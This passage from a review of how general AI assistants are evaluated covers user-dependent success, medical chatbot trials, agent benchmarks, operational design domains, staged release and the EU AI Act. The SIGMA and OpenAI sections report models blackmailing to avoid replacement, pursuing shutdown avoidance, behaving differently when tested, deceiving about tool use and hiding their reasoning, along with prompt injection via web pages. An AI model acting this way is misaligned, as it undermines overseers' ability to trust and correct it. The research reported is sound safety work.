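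Prunty and colleagues point out that they used the same model to generate the results and to analyse them. The high correlations therefore show that the calculation works if systems behave as the model assumes, but real systems may combine their abilities differently.

### How uneven are real systems?

All six systems in the workplace study had similar strengths and weaknesses. The average estimate was 5.59 for semantic memory (knowledge of facts and concepts) but 0.29 for object permanence. This fits a common complaint that AI systems fail at things people find easy. For example, Zhou and colleagues cite earlier findings that language models could solve very hard university-level mathematics problems but struggled with some basic arithmetic.

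The size of the gap is less certain. The systems correctly answered 59.0% of the items that needed semantic memory and 45.8% of those that needed object permanence. The model's assumptions about how abilities combine turned this difference of 13 percentage points into a gap of more than five levels. The estimate for object permanence was also strongly correlated with the estimate for another ability, so the data only partly separated the two. Prunty and colleagues also do not assume that level 4 on one scale is as hard for people as level 4 on another.

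Uneven performance of this kind can still be predictable. A developer who knows that a system reliably fails when it has to keep track of hidden objects can avoid using it for such tasks. Prunty and colleagues argue that a weaker system with predictable failures may be easier to deploy than a stronger one whose failures follow no pattern. The harder problem for the method is unevenness *within* a scale, where a system answers one question at level 3 correctly but fails another with identical ratings. The pairs that the demand-based predictor puts in the wrong order may include many such cases.

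### Does an intelligence score predict usefulness?

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue in *On the Measure of a Model* that no single test of general intelligence can stand in for all the others. They compare language models' scores on two versions of the ARC puzzles with their rankings on LMArena, which are based on which answers people prefer. The models that did better on ARC were not necessarily the ones people preferred. In a second comparison, models that did well on such tests did not reliably do well on three practical benchmarks, including one on extracting names and other details from text.

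These data are fairly weak. Dhar and colleagues present them as two charts and give no correlation coefficient or margin of error in their discussion, so it is hard to judge how weak the relationship is. LMArena is also an imperfect measure of usefulness, because people may prefer an answer for its tone or layout. But even a strong version of the finding would be evidence mainly against using a single score. ARC puzzles require a lot of abstraction and very little knowledge, so a method based on many abilities would also predict that ARC scores are a poor guide to how well a system answers factual questions.

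Dhar and colleagues also object to the idea of underlying abilities. They give the example of an engineer who tries to build a robot with general "athletic intelligence", and claim that no finite set of numbers could capture what handball, badminton and polo each require. This can't be right as stated, because three numbers would be enough, one for the robot's skill at each sport. However, those three numbers wouldn't predict how well the robot would play tennis. Underlying abilities are useful for prediction only if there are far fewer of them than there are tasks.

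One recommendation is to measure average performance over a diverse and representative sample of tasks, but for an assistant there is no known population of future tasks to sample from.

### Demands that the tests missed

Predictions from ability profiles can fail if a new use demands more than any test did. Suppose an airline collapses and a tour operator asks the travel assistant to bring home 400 customers with different budgets, visas and medical needs. No item in the workplace study demanded planning above level 3, so a forecast for this request would extend the curve beyond the data. Zhou and colleagues have the same problem with their best systems, some of which have estimated abilities above 5. When they fit a curve, they add an artificial point of zero success at level 20 and give it half the total weight. Estimates above 5 therefore depend partly on that choice.

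A developer can at least notice this problem in advance, because the request's rating will be higher than any in the tests. The assistant could then pass the request to a person. But a scale that stops at "5+" can't distinguish a request slightly beyond the tests from one far beyond them. The earlier version of the study proposes a second scale, from 5 to 10+, for questions that reach the top of the current one.

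A demand is harder to notice when none of the scales describes it. The scales in Zhou and colleagues' study cover only text, so they don't measure whether a system can read a photograph of a damaged suitcase or operate a booking site. They also don't record which language a request is in, so a simple question in Urdu about baggage limits might get low ratings on every scale. The predictor would then forecast success even for a system that reads Urdu badly.

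The knowledge scales are also too broad to reveal gaps in local or recent facts, such as a country's new rules on a medicine.

Developers can look for missing scales by comparing forecasts with results. If the predictor gives the assistant a 95% chance of success on each request in a group, but the assistant succeeds on only 60% of them, those requests probably share a demand that nobody has rated. Zhou and colleagues expect their list of scales to grow as new demands come to light. Like sampling for new categories of request, comparing forecasts with results works only after the requests arrive, and somebody also has to mark the assistant's answers.

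## How much depends on the user rather than the task?

The same assistant can be reliable for one person and unreliable for another who wants the same thing done. People include different facts in their requests, stop reading at different points and differ in whether they notice a mistake. A forecast based only on the task would miss the effect of these differences. In one large medical trial, language models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when researchers gave them the full case, but people using the same models named one less than 35% of the time.

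### Generality for one person

In *Your Prompt Is My Command*, Schellaert, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2023) propose *human-centred generality*, by which a system is only as general for a particular user as it is effective on that user's tasks when prompted the way that user tends to prompt. They describe such systems as extensions of a person's thinking and note that the person and the system adapt to each other.

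One simple way to write this for a user $u$ is

$$G_u = \sum_T p_u(T) \sum_w p_u(w \mid T)\, s(T, w)$$

where $p_u(T)$ is the share of the user's requests that concern task $T$, $p_u(w \mid T)$ is the probability that the user words the request as $w$, and $s(T,w)$ is the system's chance of success with that wording. The software company and the nurse in the earlier example differed only in their tasks. Wording can matter just as much. Suppose an assistant succeeds 90% of the time when a request contains all the necessary facts and 40% of the time when it doesn't. A user who supplies the facts in nine requests out of ten gets a success rate of 85%. Another who has exactly the same tasks but supplies the facts in three out of ten gets 55%.

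A success rate also ignores the work the user has to do. In a 2022 forerunner of this idea, Casares, Loe and colleagues, in *How General-Purpose Is a Language Model?*, measured that work. They asked 36 volunteers to write prompts for GPT-3 and 34 others to do the same tasks without it. Leaving out the averaging over different prompts and answers, the cost of doing $n$ similar tasks with a model is

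$$C_{H,M}(n) = \alpha D + n\big[L + \gamma(W + U) + \delta V\big]$$

$D$ is the time it takes to devise a prompt, $W$ the time to adapt it to each case, $U$ the time to find the answer in the model's output and $V$ the time to check it. $L$ measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far the result falls short of being useful, and the Greek letters put time and quality on one scale. If devising a prompt takes 60 seconds, each use takes 10 seconds and doing the task by hand takes 20 seconds, the model saves time only after the sixth task.

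The volunteers calculated discounts, wrote emails telling a customer how an investment had performed, suggested recipes and wrote songs for a two-year-old. Those using GPT-3 took longer than those working without it on the first three tasks, but there was no clear difference for songs. The GPT-3 group also rated the model's discounts and emails as less useful than the other group rated its own. A third of the email prompts left out information the model needed, compared with at most 14% for the other tasks.

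GPT-3 is far behind current models, and Casares and colleagues expected the results to change as models improved and users learned. The accounting method is still useful because even with a much better model, the user has to write the request and check the answer.

### A trial of chatbots as medical assistants

The strongest evidence about ordinary users comes from *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026). Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the best course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to one of four groups. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command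 R+), and people in the fourth used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search.

The researchers also gave each model the full scenarios without a user, and checked the participants' conversations for mentions of relevant conditions. Comparing the three results shows where the information got lost.

| Share of cases with at least one relevant condition (%) | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
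|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full scenario | 94.7 | 99.2 | 90.8 |
| Model in conversation with a participant | 65.7 | 67.0 | 73.2 |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5 | under 34.5 | under 34.5 |

On average, about 26 percentage points of the drop came from conversations in which the model never named a relevant condition. At least another 34 came from relevant conditions that were named in the conversation but missing from the participant's answer. The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high for participants who were not assigned a model as for those who used one. All the groups chose the right course of action at about the same rate, and most participants chose the wrong one.

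In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read, the user's first message left out important information, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. The models also made errors. When two users described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Users also found it hard to choose among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions that users put in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, so their choices were only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random.

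Two kinds of test without human participants failed to predict these results. The models usually passed a set of 236 medical exam questions on the same conditions, but in several cases they scored above 80% where participants scored below 20%. In the other test, language models played the patients. These simulated users named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and they did well on different scenarios than people did.

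The participants were acting out a written case, so they felt no pain and had no personal stake in the answer. Real patients might try harder, or they might be too frightened to describe their symptoms well. It is also hard to say how much of the gap comes from a lack of medical knowledge. In another randomised trial, *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 medical students worked on diagnostic cases. Those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. The students probably knew better than the first trial's participants what to ask and what to believe, but the cases also differed, so comparing the two trials can't isolate the effect of expertise.

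Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and much stronger models have come out since. They thought it unclear whether better models would help real users or just widen the gap between what a model can do alone and what people can do with it. Researchers have since answered only part of that question. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes a trial offered to 5,960 American adults through the Google Health App. It compared a chatbot that had minimal instructions with two versions of an agent that guided people through preparing for a doctor's appointment. Clinicians rated the agents' conversations as more comprehensive, better suited to each patient's circumstances, and about equally safe. People who used the agents were more likely to feel prepared and confident about what to ask. This is encouraging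 evidence that conversation design matters, but feeling prepared for an appointment is different from correctly judging how urgent a symptom is.

### Difficult users or difficult tasks?

Users can also make things harder for agents that act on their behalf. In *Beyond Ideal Instruction*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) present RUT-Bench, which separates the effect of the user from that of the task. They built 234 tasks in 59 simulated settings, such as booking systems and customer databases. They wrote one version of each task with an ideal user, then had a language model rewrite the user's messages in six less helpful ways. None of the 19 models they tested succeeded more than 40% of the time overall. These are the success rates for the best model, GPT-5.4, and the average for the five leading proprietary models.

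| The user | GPT-5.4 (%) | Average of five (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Is clear and cooperative | 44.0 | 42.9 |
| Switches between goals | 41.5 | 39.3 |
| Sets contradictory conditions | 40.2 | 33.7 |
| Adds irrelevant information | 38.5 | 35.9 |
| Is impatient or hostile | 37.2 | 38.1 |
| Refers to things that don't exist | 35.5 | 31.8 |
| Leaves out necessary details | 24.8 | 23.5 |

Performance fell by far the most when users left out details, and fairly little when they were rude. But GPT-5.4 failed more than half of the tasks even with an ideal user, so difficult users don't explain most of its failures. The marking was strict, requiring an agent to take every essential step in a permitted order and leave the database in the right state. The most common mistake was using tools in the wrong order, such as changing a record before looking it up.

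The overall score of 37.3% also gives difficult users more weight than they seem to have in practice. Six of the seven versions have a difficult user, but when Yang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 label 1,000 real conversations from WildChat, only 22.6% fell into one of those six categories. GPT-5.4's average score with the six difficult users is about 36.3%. Reweighting gives

$$0.774 \times 44.0 + 0.226 \times 36.3 \approx 42.3\%$$

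If every difficult user left out details, the result would be about 40%. The average score in this benchmark depends mostly on the tasks, but a person who habitually leaves out details would have a much worse experience than the average suggests.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that messages written by a language model may not capture how real people behave. The medical trial supports this concern, because its simulated patients were poor stand-ins for real people.

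### Do people get better with practice?

If success depends partly on how people use a system, experienced users should do better. Anthropic found some evidence for this in its February 2026 sample, where people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation. Experienced users also bring different tasks, so the company compared people doing the same narrow kind of task, such as corporate financial analysis, and the difference fell to about 3 points. When it also adjusted for factors such as model choice, type of use and the user's country, the difference was about 4 points.

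Claude judged which conversations succeeded, so it may have rated them too favourably when users wrote clearly or said they were satisfied.

The experienced users had also selected themselves. Anthropic notes that early adopters may differ from later ones, and that people who got poor results may have left. The second effect could produce a difference of this size without anybody learning anything. Suppose 100 people sign up, half of whom succeed 80% of the time and half 70%, so that the average is 75%. Six months later, 40 of the first half remain but only 10 of the second. The average among those who stayed is

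$$\frac{40 \times 80 + 10 \times 70}{50} = 78\%$$

which is 3 points higher, although each person's success rate is the same as before. To separate learning from selection, Anthropic would need to follow the same people from the day they joined, including those who later stopped.

### Requests that leave things out

Experience can teach people to include more detail, but even requests chosen for benchmarks often lack it. Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) examined 3,580 requests from five datasets used to test language models in *Contextualized Evaluations*. GPT-4o classed 18% as incomplete, such as "What is the best team in the league?", and 19% as subjective. About 76% were open-ended, with many acceptable answers. Three language models unanimously labelled 1,881 of the requests, or 53%, as needing more context.

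The researchers then wrote the missing context as questions and answers. For "Is coffee good for you?", one question might be whether the user has high blood pressure. Each request had about nine questions on average. They compared pairs of models in three ways: with no context, with context shown only to the judges, and with context shown to both the judges and the models. The results for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash were as follows, with ties making up the rest.

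| Who saw the context | Human judges: GPT-4o / Gemini wins (%) | Model judges: GPT-4o / Gemini wins (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40.2 / 48.8 | 39.1 / 53.0 |
| Judges only | 40.9 / 50.5 | 53.7 / 46.0 |
| Judges and competing models | 52.8 / 33.0 | 68.1 / 31.8 |

Gemini came out ahead without context, and GPT-4o came out ahead when everyone had it. The human judges saw only 100 requests per pair of models, which gives a margin of error of about 20 points on the difference between the two, so the lead of under 9 points they gave Gemini could easily be chance. The model judges saw all 1,881 requests, and the reversal in their results is much too large to be chance, though they may share blind spots that people don't have.

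Human judges changed their preference only when the competing models also had the context. This suggests that, at least for human judges, GPT-4o's advantage came from using facts about the user rather than guessing them. A benchmark that never supplies such facts can't measure that ability. Context also made judges agree more often. Agreement among human judges rose by 3 to 9 points, although only the largest increase was statistically significant.

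Malaviya and colleagues took GPT-4o's default answers to incomplete requests and had another model rate how well they suited different kinds of user. The answers seemed to fit Western, better-off, and young or middle-aged people best. Human ratings agreed moderately with the model's for age and culture but only weakly for income, so the finding about income is the least certain.

### One message, three right answers

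A lot can depend on facts that a user's message leaves out. In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) imagine a patient who writes that they are throwing up, feel sick and may have food poisoning, a message that three different people could send in exactly the same words.

| Who is asking | What the message leaves out | A good answer |
|---|---|---|
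| A healthy adult | Nothing important | Rest, sip fluids and watch for warning signs |
| A pregnant woman | The pregnancy | Speak to a doctor today |
| A person with diabetes | A skipped insulin dose, stomach pain and strange breathing | Get urgent care, because this may be diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood |

Suppose 960 of every 1,000 people who send the message are healthy adults, 25 are pregnant, and 15 have diabetes and have missed their insulin. These numbers are invented, but the problem would be similar with others. An assistant that always gives the first answer is right for 96% of these people, but it would score 100% on a test whose answer key assumes a healthy adult.

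The assistant can ask for the missing facts, infer them, remember them from earlier conversations, or give an answer that allows for several possibilities.

**Asking.** A question costs every user some time, and some will give up before they answer. If a question identifies a share $q$ of users who would otherwise get a harmful answer, the harm to each is $h$, and the cost of the question to each user is $c$, then asking is worthwhile when

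$$qh > c$$

Here $q$ is 0.04, so a question that catches everyone at risk is worth asking if the harm is more than 25 times as bad as the nuisance. Missed ketoacidosis easily meets that condition, while a poor book recommendation probably doesn't. With nine possible questions per request, an assistant also has to choose which ones to ask.

Hua and colleagues tested whether current models ask questions before giving medical advice. They gave three models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, four medical cases that began with vague messages. Without special instructions, the models gave self-care advice before learning anything more in 9 of 12 conversations. When told to ask first, they never gave such advice before asking a question, but their questions weren't always good. In the vomiting case, only one of the three models asked at the start about long-term illness or medicines, which would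 have revealed the patient's diabetes. The study is a small demonstration, with one run per case and no real patients.

RUT-Bench seems to point the other way, because agents that stopped to wait for clarification often failed. But Yang and colleagues made sure that an agent could work out the missing details from the conversation, so it often didn't need to stop and ask. An agent can't learn other facts, such as whether a user is pregnant, by searching a booking system.

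An assistant that infers from clues saves the user time and can often infer well if the clues are good, but it may accept a misleading one. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for medical questions, on 60 cases written by clinicians. *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, from the American Academy of Family Physicians, reports that they varied the circumstances of each case in 16 ways, which produced 960 responses. Hua and colleagues report that the system recommended insufficiently urgent care in more than half of the emergencies. In borderline cases, its recommendation was much more likely to change, usually towards less urgent care, if family or friends had played down the symptoms. The odds ratio was 11.7, which would raise a 10% chance of a change to about 57%. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval that would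 put that figure anywhere between 29% and 80%.

An assistant with a memory doesn't need to ask about a user's diabetes again if the user mentioned it last month. Malaviya and colleagues suggest memory as a source of context but did not test it. A stored fact can be out of date, as when a pregnancy has ended, or belong to somebody else, as when a parent asks on behalf of a child. Storing medical facts also puts the user's privacy at risk. Even when the researchers gave GPT-4o the context directly, it adapted unevenly, and the quality of its answers varied more across ages and genders than across many other attributes.

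The assistant can hedge by covering several possibilities in one answer. When Hua and colleagues sent the vomiting message to ChatGPT in July 2026, the reply began with food poisoning and advice about fluids and bland food. It then listed reasons to seek urgent care, including pregnancy and serious medical conditions, and asked about the user's health only at the end. The reply arguably included everything the person with diabetes needed to know, but someone in pain might have stopped reading after the food advice.

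Hedging also leaves the user to decide which possibility applies, and the participants in the medical trial were not good at that. Giving everyone the most cautious answer would avoid the problem, but in the example it would send the 15 people with diabetes to hospital along with 985 others, most of whom needed only rest and fluids.

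## What do developers and regulators do without a complete list of uses?

Developers release general assistants without knowing every task users will bring or every fact about those users. They cope in four main ways: restricting a system's uses, generating situations from a grid of categories, replaying past conversations with a new model, and releasing it gradually while watching for problems. European Union law relies on similar ideas, and has separate rules for models that can do many things and for systems with a stated purpose.

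### Stating where a system works

Companies that develop self-driving cars can state a car's operational design domain, the set of conditions it is designed to work in, without having to show that it can drive everywhere. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language*, cite an international standard under which these conditions can include weather, place, time of day and road features. They write each domain in a form that lets a program check whether a test scenario falls inside it. One example specifies Sweden, traffic on the right and a clearly marked lane 2.8 metres wide.

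A restrictive domain contains only the conditions on its list, while a permissive one contains everything except listed exclusions. The difference matters most for situations nobody thought of. Suppose the developer of a travel assistant lists flights, hotels and trains at fixed prices. A ticket that passengers can auction is outside the domain, and the assistant should pass the request to a person. If the developer had allowed everything except visa advice, the auction would be inside the domain even though nobody had tested it. Skoglund and colleagues use the restrictive form.

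Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, proposes extending these domains to general-purpose models, with a separate risk assessment for each intended application. She compares this to aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design rather than vehicles in general. She considers it unproductive to insist on first evaluating a general model for every conceivable task.

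An assessor using Khlaaf's method would describe the application under five headings: its field, the people involved, the parts of the system through which harm could arise, characteristics the law often protects, such as age or disability, and the assets at stake. They would then look for hazards under each heading and multiply each hazard's probability by its severity. Khlaaf leaves estimating those probabilities to other research. Hers is a position paper, so it doesn't show that the method finds hazards other methods miss.

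A company that builds a product on a general model can limit that product to a specific domain. An airline could restrict its assistant to bookings, for example, which would produce the kind of specialised system that El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue for. This is harder to do with a general assistant, because people buy it for its unrestricted range of uses. Limiting it to contracts and recipes would remove much of its value.

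The company also has to enforce the boundary, and AI Dungeon players showed that users can get around one. Some boundaries are hard to enforce because the system can't tell when it has crossed them. A car can detect heavy rain and stop, but a travel assistant whose domain excludes people carrying restricted medicines can't tell which users are carrying them unless it asks.

### Adding probabilities to the domain

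A domain doesn't show how often each of its conditions occurs, so two careful testers can reach different results. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives the example of a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and reports an accuracy of 94%. The other uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and reports 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy there would be

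$$\frac{4}{7} \times 95\% + \frac{3}{7} \times 85\% \approx 90.7\%$$

Wiesbrock therefore attaches probabilities to the domain. Specifying the probability of every combination would be impractical, but the ten facts about a user that gave almost ten million combinations have only 50 values in total. His method starts with the probability of each value and how the facts depend on one another, such as that summer is usually warmer than winter. An algorithm fills in the remaining probabilities, and testers can draw random cases from the resulting model. He shows how to build such a model for automatic trains.

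The number of dangerous cases in a test sample can depend heavily on how the developer assumes facts about users are related. Suppose 2% of travellers carry a certain medicine and 5% change planes in a country that bans it. If the two are independent, 0.1% of travellers do both. But the true share could be anything from zero, if everyone with the medicine avoids that country, to 2%, if they all go through it. A sample of 10,000 trips might contain no dangerous cases, about 10 or about 200, depending on the developer's assumption. Railway engineers can check their assumptions against weather records and track maps, but the developer of a new assistant has no comparable records of its future users.

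### Generating situations from a grid

Developers can also divide possible situations into a grid and generate examples for each cell. In *SIGMA*, Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026) crossed 12 domains with three sources of danger to get 36 cells. The domains included health, education, engineering and personal relationships. The sources of danger were a malicious user, malicious instructions hidden in material such as a web page or email, and a model with an incentive to pursue its own goals or avoid oversight.

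Zhang and colleagues used the grid to create training tasks, not tests. An open language model, Qwen 3.6-27B, wrote 935 starting scenarios, an average of about 26 per cell, and developed them into 7,137 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differed in one important fact, such as whether the assistant had permission to act, so that they called for different behaviour. The researchers then trained the model on its own answers, which it had judged against a written set of principles. They tested it on four existing benchmarks before and after training.

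| Benchmark | What it measures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | How far the model carries out harmful requests (lower is better) | 22.6 | 14.8 |
| Agentic Misalignment | How often an email agent facing replacement acts unethically, in % (lower is better) | 79.1 | 3.8 |
| InstrumentalEval | How often the model pursues goals such as avoiding shutdown, in % (lower is better) | 56.6 | 19.7 |
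| SycophancyEval | How often the model ends on the right answer after a user objects, in % (higher is better) | 84.2 | 86.3 |

These are large improvements, and they carried over to a new format. The training tasks were single chat messages, while Zhang and colleagues say that in the tests an agent acts over several turns. But most of the tests covered subjects already in the grid. An email agent that blackmails someone to avoid being replaced is clearly a case of a model serving its own ends, and AgentHarm's harmful requests resemble those of a malicious user. The test with an objecting user is probably the furthest from the grid, because the user need not be malicious. It showed the smallest improvement, although its score was already high. A more direct test would leave a domain or a source of danger out of training and then test the model on it.

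The grid's own contribution is also unclear. A simpler method, which used prompts from the same 36 cells and answers written with the principles in view, reduced the Agentic Misalignment score to 11.6%, so the principles may account for much of the improvement. When Zhang and colleagues varied the number of attempts to write a task pair from each starting scenario, the score was 9.8% with one attempt, 1.1% with two and 3.8% with eight. More tasks from the same scenarios soon stopped helping, but the experiment doesn't show whether more cells would have helped.

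A grid covers only the categories that someone thought to include. None of the 12 domains is travel or law, though some legal and travel problems would fit under business. The three sources of danger don't include an honest user who forgets to mention something important, such as a medicine in their luggage. A developer could add this as a fourth source once someone thinks of it. Even within a cell, the examples depend on what the model writing them can generate.

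### Replaying past conversations

Developers can test new models on situations that users have already provided. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues replayed past ChatGPT conversations with new models to forecast the rates of 20 types of misbehaviour, such as deceiving users about which tools the model had used. The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a forecast with that error would be 15 or about 6.7 in 100,000.

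When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, forecasts made by replaying conversations got the direction right 84% of the time. OpenAI's existing tests use prompts that had caused trouble before, and cover only prohibited content. On that content, the replay forecasts were right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the existing tests.

A much simpler forecast, that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, was harder to beat. For GPT-5.4, replaying conversations gave a better forecast for 11 of the 20 types of misbehaviour, but was no better overall on the measure the researchers had chosen in advance. Among the 11 types whose rates changed substantially, it did better for 8. Developers most need to know about these large changes, but before release they can't be sure which types will be affected.

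Replaying conversations also makes it harder for a model to detect that it is being tested, which matters because a model may behave better when it detects a test. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with almost 100% of conventional test cases.

Agents are harder to test this way because they may send messages or delete files, and developers can't safely let an unreleased model do this on live systems. Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the responses of the agent's tools, using about 120,000 records of coding work by OpenAI's staff. They gave the simulator the original record, the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to some services. They then had a third model pick which of two records was real. It chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from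 guessing. When the simulator lacked the extra information, the third model chose the simulated record only 11.6% of the time.

Companies that build products on these models can use a simpler form of simulation. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the bank Nubank tests its customer-service agents in simulated conversations before customers use them. A batch of 100 takes less than ten minutes. The simulations revealed failed tool calls and a setup that lacked the software needed to interpret tool calls. But any tool that could change a customer's records returned an artificial response, so the simulations couldn't expose errors in the bank's own systems. Nubank uses them as a first screen, then evaluates the agents in live use.

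Old conversations, like any sample of past use, can't show the uses that a new ability will create. If a travel assistant that could only recommend flights gains the ability to book them, replaying its logs would test its recommendations, but not what happens if it buys the same ticket twice.

More data would help with rare failures in familiar uses. OpenAI doesn't expect its current method to measure misbehaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling extra conversations of the riskier kinds and then correcting for their greater share of the sample. They acknowledge that even this wouldn't be enough to detect new dangers that old conversations don't bring out.

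### Releasing in stages

A developer eventually has to let some people use a new ability to learn what they will do with it. A staged release limits the harm while the developer finds out. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 this way, publishing four versions of increasing size between February and November 2019.

Suppose a new assistant will eventually handle a million conversations a day, and one in 20,000 will end in a wrong payment. A full release would cause about 700 wrong payments in two weeks. If the developer first gives the assistant to 1% of users, about seven would occur in that time, which is probably enough to reveal the problem. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would have about a 1.4% chance of appearing during the two-week limited release. The first users may also differ from later ones, especially if they volunteered or the developer chose them.

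Monitoring has to continue after release. Williams and colleagues measure real conversations after release in the same way they measured the replayed ones before it. They check whether they missed an important type of misbehaviour, whether each rate moved in the direction they predicted, and how close their forecasts were. Using the same measurements makes the forecasts easier to trust or reject, because the company can't change its definition of misbehaviour after seeing the results.

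A problem can persist after it is found. GPT-5.4 used its web browser as a calculator, a behaviour that first appeared in GPT-5.1. A later analysis concluded that an automated review of replayed conversations would have found the behaviour before GPT-5.1 was released.

A rise in misbehaviour after a release is weak evidence that the new model caused it. For the typical type of misbehaviour in this study, the rate varied more during a single model's release than from one model to the next. OpenAI was also adjusting its instructions to the models during the same period, and users' requests may have changed.

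Monitoring can miss failures that leave no sign in the conversation. A traveller who follows an assistant's bad advice and has their medicine confiscated at the border may never tell the assistant. Deception is also difficult to detect, and detecting it often depends on a model revealing its intentions in its written reasoning. Williams and colleagues warn that future models may produce less readable reasoning or learn to hide their intentions.

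### General-purpose models in European law

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has separate rules for models and for the systems built from them. It defines a general-purpose model as one that displays significant generality and is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks". This wording combines two of the tests that Uuk and colleagues assessed before the Act was final, the number of tasks and how well the system performs them. The Act contains no list of tasks and no passing score. For the most capable models, it uses a measure of training computation, which is much easier to count than tasks. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations.

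| Category | How something falls into it | Provider's main duties |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model | It can do a wide range of tasks competently | Document the model and its testing; inform companies that build on it; have a copyright policy; publish a summary of the training data |
| General-purpose model with systemic risk | It also has high-impact capabilities | Also evaluate the model, including with deliberate attempts to make it fail; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; protect it from cyberattacks |
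| High-risk system | Its intended purpose is in a listed area, such as hiring or credit, or it is a safety component of certain regulated products | Manage risks throughout the system's life; check data quality; keep records; give instructions; allow human oversight; ensure suitable accuracy and robustness |

The Act puts some duties on the developer of a general model without requiring a separate risk assessment for every application. The provider of a system for a high-risk use is responsible for assessing that use in detail, which is close to Khlaaf's proposal. If a company ranks job applicants with a general assistant that isn't classed as high-risk, the company may become the provider of a high-risk system and take on those duties.

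A system's intended purpose is the use its provider intends, as stated in the instructions, sales material and technical documents. Providers therefore have considerable influence over which duties apply to them, though they can't advertise a use and then exclude it in the small print. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, makes the provider's purpose decisive for safety components as well. According to its introduction, a system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. A system intended only for convenience or user assistance does not have a safety function, even if it operates inside a regulated product.

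### Reasonably foreseeable misuse

The provider of a high-risk system must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is use outside the intended purpose that could result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Suppose a company sells software that ranks applicants for warehouse jobs. A manager might well use it to decide which existing staff to dismiss, because both decisions involve comparing workers. The company should assess that risk before selling the software, even if the instructions forbid this use.

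The rule doesn't require a complete list of misuses, but it covers only those a provider could reasonably have predicted. The Act partly makes up for this by requiring providers to collect information after a system goes on sale and to evaluate any further risks that information reveals. Once this process uncovers a misuse that nobody predicted, the provider has to deal with it, much as a hazard in automated driving moves from unknown to known when someone discovers it.

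The idea is harder to apply to a general assistant, because misuse is defined as a departure from the intended purpose, and very little departs from the purpose of helping with almost anything a user asks. The 2026 amendment avoids this difficulty for one kind of harm by naming the harmful output. It bans the sale of systems intended to generate sexual images of children, or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. It also bans systems without that purpose if they can reproducibly generate such images, this outcome is reasonably foreseeable, and they lack adequate safeguards.

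Those safeguards must account for foreseeable ways around them, and providers must respond when they observe or receive reports of misuse. This rule can apply to a general image generator without anyone listing its other uses. But lawmakers could write the rule only because they already knew about the harm.

### When the duties apply

The amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, also postponed the duties for high-risk systems. For stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and credit, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, National Law Review reports. The date for high-risk systems built into products is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a trade association. The reason given in the amendment's introduction is that delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

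Since August 2025, companies that develop general-purpose models have had to document them and pass information to their customers. A customer that turns such a model into a hiring tool does not have to carry out the Act's risk assessment for that use until December 2027.
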